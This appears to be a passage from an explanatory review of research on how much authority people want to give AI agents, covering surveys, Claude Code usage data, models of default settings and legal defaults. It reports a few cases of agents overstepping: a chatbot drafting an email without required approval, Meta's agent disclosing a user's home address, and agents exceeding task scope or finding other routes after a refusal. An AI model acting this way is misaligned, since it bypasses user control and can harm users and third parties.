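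About 12 percent of respondents wanted AI to change its behaviour with the situation, on request or to suit them personally, while about 1 percent specifically opposed personalization. Respondents from Nordic countries were 19 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to want AI that adapts. People in Nordic countries were also the least willing to accept AI in the four roles, so perhaps some of them would accept it more readily if they could set its limits. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale tested many such relationships without predicting them in advance, so the 19-point difference may be due to chance.

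## Scenario studies and usage records on how much the task matters

A woman might let an agent book her flights but not manage her pension, while her brother might do the opposite. Researchers would miss this difference if they asked only about delegation in general. To detect it, they have to ask the same people about several decisions or observe what those people let an agent do in each case.

### Nine areas of life

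Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American respondents about nine tasks each, one from each of nine areas of life. A computer picked each task at random from five in that area, so the survey covered 45 tasks. Respondents rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), which produced 2,601 ratings.

| Area | Two of its tasks | Average (0–4) |
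|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights, making packing lists | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments, translating | 2.37 |
| Learning | Making flashcards, writing code | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes, checking for gas leaks | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling subscriptions, budgeting | 2.07 |
| Work | Claiming expenses, reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Tracking medication, interpreting symptoms | 1.95 |
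| Creative work | Writing stories, editing videos | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal, finding ways to cope | 1.51 |

Everyone rated every area, so these differences don't come from different people answering. But a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that area accounted for only about 4 percent of the variance in ratings, and about half of that came from mental health. The task may matter more than the area, because each area's average combines five tasks as different as claiming expenses and choosing whom to interview. Each task had fewer than 60 ratings on average, too few for Wheeler and colleagues to compare tasks reliably.

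The other 96 percent includes random error and differences between people in how much they would hand over in general, though Wheeler and colleagues don't report how large those differences are. It also includes disagreements about which tasks to hand over. Suppose the woman gives flights a 4 and her pension a 0, and her brother gives the opposite ratings. Both people average 2 and so do both tasks, so you need to know both the person and the task to predict any of the four ratings. People may disagree in this way about personal finance, which had the second-highest share of respondents who wanted the AI to do nothing (18.7 percent) and the third-highest share who wanted it to do everything (17.0 percent).

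Other studies differ on how much the task matters. In Yankouskaya and colleagues' 35-country survey, the difference between roles such as AI companion and AI doctor accounted for about 6 percent of the variance in people's yes-or-no answers, by a similar calculation. People's general willingness seemed to matter much more, though a habit of agreeing with statements may have exaggerated its effect. But when Raveendhran and colleagues had managers choose between AI and personal contact, the type of topic accounted for about 19 percent. They had deliberately compared sensitive topics with routine ones, and a study that compares very different tasks will find that the task matters more. Whether the task or the person matters more therefore depends on which tasks are compared. Differences between users may be the main problem for an agent that only books travel, but an agent that handles everything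 from recipes to medication also has to deal with large differences between tasks.

### Trust, savings and lost fulfilment

Trust in the AI was the strongest of the factors that Wheeler and colleagues linked to wanting more automation. With the other factors held constant, people wanted 0.47 points more automation for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale, so someone who trusted the AI completely would want about 1.9 points more than someone who didn't trust it at all. People also wanted 0.20 points more for each extra point of wanting the AI to lead, and 0.07 points more for each extra point of expected savings. Those who had already used AI for the task wanted 0.16 points more than those who hadn't. People wanted 0.08 points less for each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling.

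Concern about privacy was high for both mental health and money, but it made no difference once the model included the other factors. Income, political orientation and general attitude to AI had no statistically significant effect. The model also included age, gender and education, but Wheeler and colleagues give no estimates for them.

Trust and desired automation may be correlated because more trusting people want more automation for every task, or because each person wants more of it for the tasks where they trust the AI most. The model combines these two effects. A developer would need to separate them, because one setting per user might be enough in the first case, while each user would need different settings for different tasks in the second. Respondents also rated trust and automation within minutes of each other, so the two answers may partly reflect the same general feeling about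 a task.

The sample was unusually comfortable with AI. Sixty-two percent of respondents had a positive attitude to it, and 54 percent used chatbots or similar tools at least daily. The task might matter less to people who rarely use AI, because they would refuse to use it for nearly every task, or it might matter more, because they would accept it for only a few trivial ones.

### Whether people want bounded autonomy

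Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps authority over the important decisions. Some of the ratings support this. Only 15 percent were in favour of handing over the entire task. Respondents trusted a team of a human and an AI more than an AI alone (3.43 against 3.02 out of 5), and when rating how much they wanted the AI to lead such a team, they averaged somewhat below "a moderate amount".

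However, the main question was about how much of the task the AI should do, not who should decide. The written answers are more direct evidence, but they are ambiguous. Respondents asked for assistance, such as suggestions or explanations, in 66.2 percent of the usable answers. They asked the AI to do the task in 48.0 percent, and asked for both in 25.6 percent. So in about 22 percent they asked the AI to do the task without asking for assistance, more than twice the 8.8 percent in which they explicitly kept approval or the final say.

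About another 41 percent asked the AI to help with the task but not to do it, and many of them probably meant to keep the decision but didn't mention it. The answers are therefore reasonable evidence that many people want to keep authority over decisions, but much weaker evidence that most people want an agent to act on its own and come back for approval, which is what developers usually mean by bounded autonomy.

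One researcher developed the categories and applied them to all the answers, discussing unclear cases with the rest of the team. No second person coded the answers independently, so we can't tell how much the percentages depend on that researcher's judgement. An answer such as "show me the choices first" could count as assistance, oversight or both. When two people independently classified some of Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's answers about AI behaviour, they agreed only moderately. The survey also asked for a written answer only from people who wanted the AI to do at least a little of the task, so the percentages leave out those who wanted to keep all of it.

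### Tasks at work

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) examined 844 tasks in 104 American occupations, with input from 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts. According to Wheeler and colleagues, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought was technically necessary.

The workers weren't necessarily wrong. The experts were judging what AI can do, while a worker may want to stay involved because she enjoys the task, would be blamed for mistakes or fears losing her job. An editor could agree that an AI can choose the headlines and still want to choose them herself. For the other half or so, workers wanted no more involvement than the experts thought necessary.

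An equal partnership also leaves open who decides when the worker and the AI disagree. The shared role in patient surveys has the same weakness. Because different occupations involve different tasks, some of the variation between tasks may come from differences between the people who do them. Accountants and designers, for example, could differ in how much control they want in general.

### Control against better results

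People may say they want control without considering what they would give up for it. Schaap and Bosse tested this by varying both who had the final say and how good the results would be. In one version of their investment experiments, participants chose between an expert who would only advise, with an estimated profit of 3 percent, and an algorithm that would decide for them, with 21 percent. A third experiment used dating instead of investing, and the algorithm or expert would pick a match with 75 or 95 percent accuracy.

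The table shows roughly how much of the variance in people's preferences came from each factor, with the effects for the algorithm and the expert added together.

| Experiment | Better results | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 46% | 3% |
| Investment of a real £1 | 46% | Under 1% |
| Imagined dating service | 18% | 28% |

In the dating experiment, when only one option gave participants the final say, they clearly preferred it. When both offered the same control, they leaned slightly towards the human. Schaap and Bosse suggest that dating is more subjective and closer to people's identity than investing is. This is plausible, since most people care whom they date but not which shares make them a profit.

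The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a profit of 21 percent is seven times as large as one of 3 percent, while 95 percent accuracy is only about a quarter higher than 75 percent. If the better investment had offered 4 percent instead of 21, control might have mattered more than profit in investing too. The larger role of control in dating could therefore come partly from the numbers the researchers picked.

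Each experiment also used different participants, and each participant made only one choice, so the results show that people on average care more about control in one case than in another, but not whether any individual does. The total number of participants is uncertain, because the abstract gives 841 but the three samples add up to 631.

### What users of a coding agent permit

The best public records of what people let agents do come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when users had to approve each action by default but could turn on automatic approval.

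People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.) Anthropic thinks this is because new users check every step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

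This is probably part of the explanation, but not every interruption is supervision. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, 32 percent of interruptions were to supply missing technical information or correct a mistake, but 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who approve each step can also stop the agent by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt it.

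The records may also make individuals seem to change more than they do. The study came out in February 2026 and included only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such people may have liked delegating from the start. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 stop using the product, the share who approve automatically rises from 20 to 40 percent without anyone changing their habits. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session to their last.

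Even among the heaviest users, more than half of sessions didn't use full automatic approval. So experience doesn't lead everyone to the same setting, although one person may also use different settings for different projects.

### What to do and how to do it

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used Claude to identify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions and judge who made each one. Users made about 70 percent of planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20 percent of execution decisions, such as which files to change. If the classification is right, people keep more authority over the purpose of the work than over its details, and someone who approves every command automatically could still make all the decisions she cares about.

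People who seemed to know more about the task gave the agent more to do at a time. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Bandura thought people use proxies partly because they lack skill, but here the more skilled people handed over more work. Perhaps experts can describe what they want more precisely and recognise a bad result. They may not be giving up more authority, since a precise instruction leaves the agent less to decide.

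Anthropic (2026) gave researchers from Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab access to summaries of Claude conversations from April and May 2026, on software and other subjects. The researchers found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. But consequential tasks were most common when people wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions, and someone who asks an AI whether to sign a contract still makes the decision. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted.

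### Habit, convenience and product design

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them. The gap suggests that people care more about the overall approach than about each command, and they can approve a command without having thought about it. But most commands are routine, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

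An experiment described in the same article gives better evidence of habit. In it, 1,053 paid testers received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, mixed in with ordinary permission requests. They refused it about 17 percent of the time early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is the rubber-stamping Feng and colleagues warned about. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was using the result to argue for fewer requests. Still, most of those who approved the command probably didn't want the agent to run it.

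Convenience matters too. A quarter of sessions in which people worked with Claude Code directly began with permission requests turned off. Some of these users may have been happy for the agent to decide, while others may have wanted a say over a few important actions but disliked answering many requests to get it. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, a person was involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on the most complex ones, probably because complex tasks have too many steps for anyone to check each one, not because people care less about them.

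The product also determines which choices people can make. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans for individuals and small teams would no longer ask for approval by default. Instead, a separate automated check would allow safe actions and block risky ones. Records from after the change will show people approving far fewer actions, even if they want as much control as before. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, and developers' design decisions also partly determine the behaviour that researchers later observe.

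### Who is missing from the records

People who don't want an agent to act for them may never install one, so usage records leave out many of the people who most want to keep their decisions. They also stop covering people who try an agent and give up. Anthropic found that when a coding session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Those figures are for abandoned sessions, not for people who stopped using the product, but repeated failures would discourage many people from coming back.

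Claude Code users also mostly do software work, where they can often test the result and undo a mistake. Someone who lets an agent rewrite a program may not let it choose a school for his daughter. Some users have little choice about the settings, because a company can set them for all its employees. The published figures don't compare users by age, income or country, so they can't show whether the group differences in surveys also appear in what people let agents do.

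## Whether one default for AI decision authority can suit everyone

When a company releases an AI agent, it has to set how much the agent may decide, without yet knowing what any particular user wants. It could choose one default for everyone, one for each country or age group, or one for each kind of task. It could also infer a setting from each person's behaviour, or ask people to choose when they start. It can combine these policies, but each relies on different facts about users.

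### How strongly defaults affect choices

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared people who got an option unless they refused it with people who got it only if they asked. In yes-or-no choices, people were about 27 percentage points more likely to end up with the option when it was the default. But the effect varied widely. It was clearly positive in 46 datasets, not statistically significant in 10, and negative in 2.

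Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had. Users will probably see an agent's default as both, since many will assume that the company recommends it. But the data comes from studies collected up to May 2017, so none of it is about today's agents.

White and colleagues (2021) found in *The Limits of Defaults* that defaults had more influence when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. People often use agents to save time and may skip the settings to get to their first task, so an agent's default could have a lot of influence.

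### The best single default

Suppose each user has a preferred level of AI authority between 0 (the agent decides nothing) and 100 (it decides everything). The average preference is 50 and the standard deviation is 20. Suppose also that the loss from a bad fit is the squared distance between the user's preference and the default, so being 20 points away is four times as bad as being 10 points away. (All of these assumptions are invented.) Then

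average loss = variance of preferences + (average preference − default)².

The variance is 20², or 400, whatever default the company chooses. The best default is therefore 50, which makes the second term zero. The typical error is then the square root of the average loss, or 20. A default of 60 would raise the average loss to 500 and the typical error to 22.4.

This result depends on squaring the distance, but not on how preferences are distributed around the average. If half of users want 30 and the other half want 70, the average and the best default are both still 50, although nobody wants 50, and the standard deviation is still 20.

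Users can change a default. Suppose they switch to their preferred level whenever the default is more than 15 points away. If preferences follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 45 percent of users will switch, and the rest will typically be about 8 points from what they want. The share who switch depends heavily on the distribution. Everyone would switch in the population divided between 30 and 70. But if 84 percent wanted exactly 50, 8 percent wanted 0 and 8 percent wanted 100, only 16 percent would switch, even though the average and standard deviation are the same in all three cases.

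In the bell-curve case, if everyone who would be better off switching did so, the typical error across all users would fall from 20 to about 6, ignoring the trouble of changing the setting. A single default would then suit people fairly well. But many people put off changing defaults that don't suit them. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) reports that when American companies automatically enrolled employees in a retirement savings plan at 2 or 3 percent of pay, the median employee typically took more than two years to change the rate. If only a third of the users who would be better off switching did so, the typical error would be about 17.

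### Defaults for countries and age groups

Country averages could improve the fit slightly. If country explained 8.7 percent of the variance, as it did for perceived control in the 38-country survey, giving each country its own average as the default would reduce the typical error from 20 to 19.1. The 8 percent share for willingness to let AI take on various roles gives 19.2. In general,

typical error = 20 × √(1 − share of variance explained).

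This formula also relies on squared distance, but not on a bell curve. It assumes that the company knows each country's true average. To halve the error, the company would need information that explained 75 percent of the variance. Helping dissatisfied users change the setting would do far more good than knowing where they live.

Country defaults can also be criticized for stereotyping people. A woman in Osaka who likes to make her own decisions might get an agent that acts more freely because other people in Japan prefer that. She may reasonably resent a company treating her differently because of her nationality, even though a single default is also a guess about her, based on an even broader average, and she can change either one. An improvement of less than one point is a poor reason to set defaults by country.

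Defaults based on age have the same problem. Carroll and colleagues note that employers rarely give different employees different savings defaults, partly because of legal concerns about unequal treatment. One exception is funds that adjust their investments to a person's expected retirement date, which were the default in half of plans with automatic enrolment by 2007. Age is relevant there because it affects when people will need the money. It is a much weaker guide to how much someone wants an agent to decide, and today's differences between age groups may not last.

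### Defaults for different tasks

Preferences alone are only a modest reason to vary the default by task. The area of life explained about 4 percent of the variance in how much Wheeler and colleagues' respondents would hand over, so setting the default by area would reduce the typical error to 19.6. Even the 19 percent explained in the experiment with managers would reduce it only to 18.

A better reason is that mistakes do more harm in some tasks than in others. An agent that asks too often wastes the user's time, but one that oversteps may do something the user can't undo. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites a newspaper report that Meta's agent gave out a user's home address without permission, which sent a buyer to his house. Squared distance penalizes overstepping and asking too often equally, so the model needs a different measure of loss.

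Suppose instead that the loss is proportional to the distance, and that each point of overstepping costs four times as much as each point of asking too often. Raising the default by one point then costs 4 for every user who wants less AI authority than the default and saves 1 for every user who wants more. It is worth raising until

4 × share of users who want less = 1 × share of users who want more.

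This happens when 20 percent of users want less than the default and 80 percent want more. The best default is therefore the 20th percentile of preferences, which is about 33 on the bell curve. The table shows how the best default changes depending on how harmful overstepping is.

| Cost of overstepping compared with asking too often | Best default |
|---|---|
| The same | 50 |
| Twice as high | 41 |
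| Four times as high | 33 |
| Nine times as high | 24 |

The default moves because the two kinds of error are weighted unequally. With equal weights, a proportional loss gives 50 again. With the unequal weights, the best default is the 20th percentile of whatever distribution the population has, which would be 30 in the population divided between 30 and 70. If overstepping were four times as bad but the loss still grew with squared distance, the best default on the bell curve would be about 39.

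A company could therefore use very different defaults for two tasks even if people's preferences about them were identical. It might let an agent draft letters freely because the user will read them anyway, but require approval before it transfers money. Feng and colleagues similarly think an agent that asks only for occasional approval suits tasks with many low-stakes decisions, while users should direct the work themselves when mistakes would be serious and the task needs expertise.

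The harm from an AI agent's mistakes is hard to estimate and differs between users, since some can recover from a mistake more easily than others. Still, a company can use refunds and complaints to gauge that harm, which is probably easier than measuring its users' personalities.

### Settings inferred from behaviour

An agent could also start by asking often and take on more authority as its user approves its actions. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems for managing agents' permissions. Five use context, such as the user's request, to predict what the user would allow, and another uses past permission decisions.

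Such a system could fit people much better than a group default because most of the variation is between individuals. In the 35-country survey, country and people's general willingness together accounted for 52 percent of the variance. A system that learned both perfectly would reduce the typical error to about 14, and learning each person's preferences for particular tasks could reduce it further.

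An approval doesn't necessarily show what someone wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. An agent that gained authority with every approval might therefore gain the most authority from its most tired users. Once it stopped asking, they would also have fewer chances to refuse, so the mistake could persist. Michael and Roesner found two systems that update permissions from users' decisions without letting users prevent or reverse the updates.

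Many people may not want personalized defaults. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, reports that most people rejected shopping based on predictions from their previous choices and preferred to choose for themselves. He had been more optimistic in *Deciding by Default* (2013), which argues that personalized defaults have most of the advantages of asking people to choose without the disadvantages, at least when people can trust whoever designs them. A company that charges by usage may not meet that condition, since it can earn more when its agent works without stopping.

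A reasonable compromise is for the agent to propose taking on more authority and wait for the user to agree. After a few refusals, it could reduce its authority without asking, because consulting the user too often usually does less harm than consulting them too rarely.

### Asking people to choose

Requiring a choice can work well when people would otherwise put it off. Carroll and colleagues studied a large American financial company that gave new employees 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. Only about 5 percent failed to return it. In November 1997, the company switched to a telephone system under which new employees who did nothing stayed out of the plan. Three months after being hired, employees who had received the form were 28 percentage points more likely to be in the plan than those hired after the switch.

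People who had to choose soon picked, on average, savings rates similar to those the later employees took up to 30 months to reach. So the form seems to have sped up decisions people would eventually have made anyway. The comparison isn't perfect, because the company hired the two groups in different years and changed other features of the plan. But Carroll and colleagues think those changes made the plan more attractive, so the form's true effect may be larger.

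They also built a model to work out when a required choice is better than a default. As in the first model above, loss depends on the squared distance between what people want and what they have. But the effort of switching varies from day to day, and people tend to put it off. The best policy depends on how much people differ and how much they procrastinate:

- If people want similar things and don't procrastinate too much, the best default is in the middle.
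- If people want very different things but procrastinate only a little, the best default may be off to one side. It suits some people, and others dislike it enough to change it immediately.
- If people want different things and procrastinate a lot, it is best to make them choose.

The best default for an AI agent isn't always the one that the fewest people change. A cautious default could be better even if more people change it, because its constant requests encourage users who want to delegate more to adjust the setting. Users who want more control have less reason to change a permissive default, since they may never notice what the agent decided without them.

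One objection to asking people is that they may not understand the risks. Carroll and colleagues accept this for investments, where they think a well-chosen default is probably better than a required choice. They suggest that employees choose how much to save while the company provides a default investment. An agent could similarly ask how much it may spend without approval and whether it may send messages in the user's name, while its developer decides which computer commands are dangerous. First-time users may struggle even with these questions, so it would be sensible to ask again after a few weeks.

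Others understand the choice but don't want to make it. Sunstein calls forcing them to choose "choice-requiring paternalism" and suggests "simplified active choosing", which lets people take a default instead. This would suit people like the quarter of participants in Freundt and colleagues' experiment who would give up money to have a stranger choose for them.

A default may also create the preferences it is meant to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues cite a company that began to enrol new employees in its savings plan automatically. Employees it hadn't enrolled this way then moved their own investments towards the new default fund. They didn't move their savings rates towards the default rate, perhaps because they knew more about how much to save than about where to invest. Most people know little about AI agents, so they may well treat an agent's default as advice.

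People may still have preferences of their own. A company could randomly assign new users different defaults and ask all of them to choose a setting a year later. If the groups chose similar settings, the default would have had little lasting influence on what people wanted. If they chose very different ones, the company couldn't justify its default by saying users had come to like it.

### What agents do by default

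Michael and Roesner tested five widely used products in late May and early June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are desktop agents, and ChatGPT's agent mode controls a remote web browser.

| Product | Whether it asked before acting | What users could change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | By default, but an AI reviewer sometimes approved actions instead | Each permission: always allow, ask or block |
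| Claude Cowork | At least some of the time | They could give access to files, but not withdraw it from that session |
| ChatGPT chat mode | For every action that needed permission | They could not approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | No | They could not set permissions for the browser |
| Codex | By default | They could turn on an AI reviewer for the whole session |

Most of these products therefore had cautious defaults, but the labels weren't always reliable. When Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to require approval, it still created an email draft without asking. Defaults also change quickly. Claude Code moved away from asking for approval only about two months after these tests.

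Asking users to approve everything can be self-defeating. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A low default may therefore give users less control in practice than a moderate one, which the models above do not account for.

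The lack of intermediate settings makes this worse. Michael and Roesner found that the main alternative to frequent requests was often an AI reviewer that users had little or no control over. Suppose a user wants an AI autonomy level of 50 but can choose only 15 or 90. Neither suits her, and she may pick 90 just to stop the interruptions.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system of agents for scientific computing that uses a middle setting by default. The agents can read files and edit the user's project without asking, but need approval for riskier changes and before submitting a job. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests improving approval requests by showing whether the user could reverse an action, since deleting a file that is easy to restore is very different from making a permanent change.

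### Legal defaults

Laws also set defaults for automated decisions, mainly those that organisations make about people. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a computer's refusal of a loan application. The article allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. People can still ask for a human to intervene under the contract and consent exceptions.

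In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article to list the cases in which such decisions are allowed, and making the exception for contracts easier to use. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further, generally permitting significant automated decisions unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them contest it or ask for human intervention.

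In the EU, the default is a human decision, with exceptions, while the UK usually allows automated decisions and lets people object. If people stick with legal defaults as they do with other defaults, many in the UK who would prefer a human decision will never ask for one. Neither law specifies how much a person's own AI agent may decide when it books her a flight. The laws matter more when a bank's agent makes a decision about her, because the bank chose the setting and she bears the consequences.

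### Limits that users can't change

A user's own agent can harm other people too. A landlord might be happy for his agent to reject tenants without consulting him, but the tenants would suffer from its mistakes. Suppose each extra point of AI authority causes a fixed amount of harm to others. Adding this to the squared distance gives

total loss = (user's preference − setting)² + harm per point × setting.

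The best setting is then the user's preference minus half the harm per point. If the harm is 20 per point, that is 10 points below what the user wants. This is true even for a user who understood the risks and chose carefully, so solving the problem requires a limit that the user can't remove, rather than a better default or an active choice.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body test agents and certify the highest level of autonomy each may have in a particular setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent new tools or using it in another setting. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* likewise calls for stricter governance at higher levels of autonomy. *PegasusAI Studio* describes a simpler limit, under which agents always ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off approval for routine commands. They also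 ask before changing files outside the user's project, because they could otherwise alter their own permissions.

Some users will object that such limits ignore their preferences, which is a good objection when the user bears all the risk, but not when other people do. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", which would let people adjust an AI to their liking as long as they don't break certain community rules. Within such bounds, the landlord could let his agent schedule every viewing and repair without asking him, but not reject a tenant.

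But limits on specific actions may not be enough. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents can exceed the scope of a task while respecting their permissions, and they look for another way to proceed when a user refuses a request. If the landlord's agent is not allowed to reject applicants but can choose whom to invite to viewings, it can still exclude people by not inviting them.
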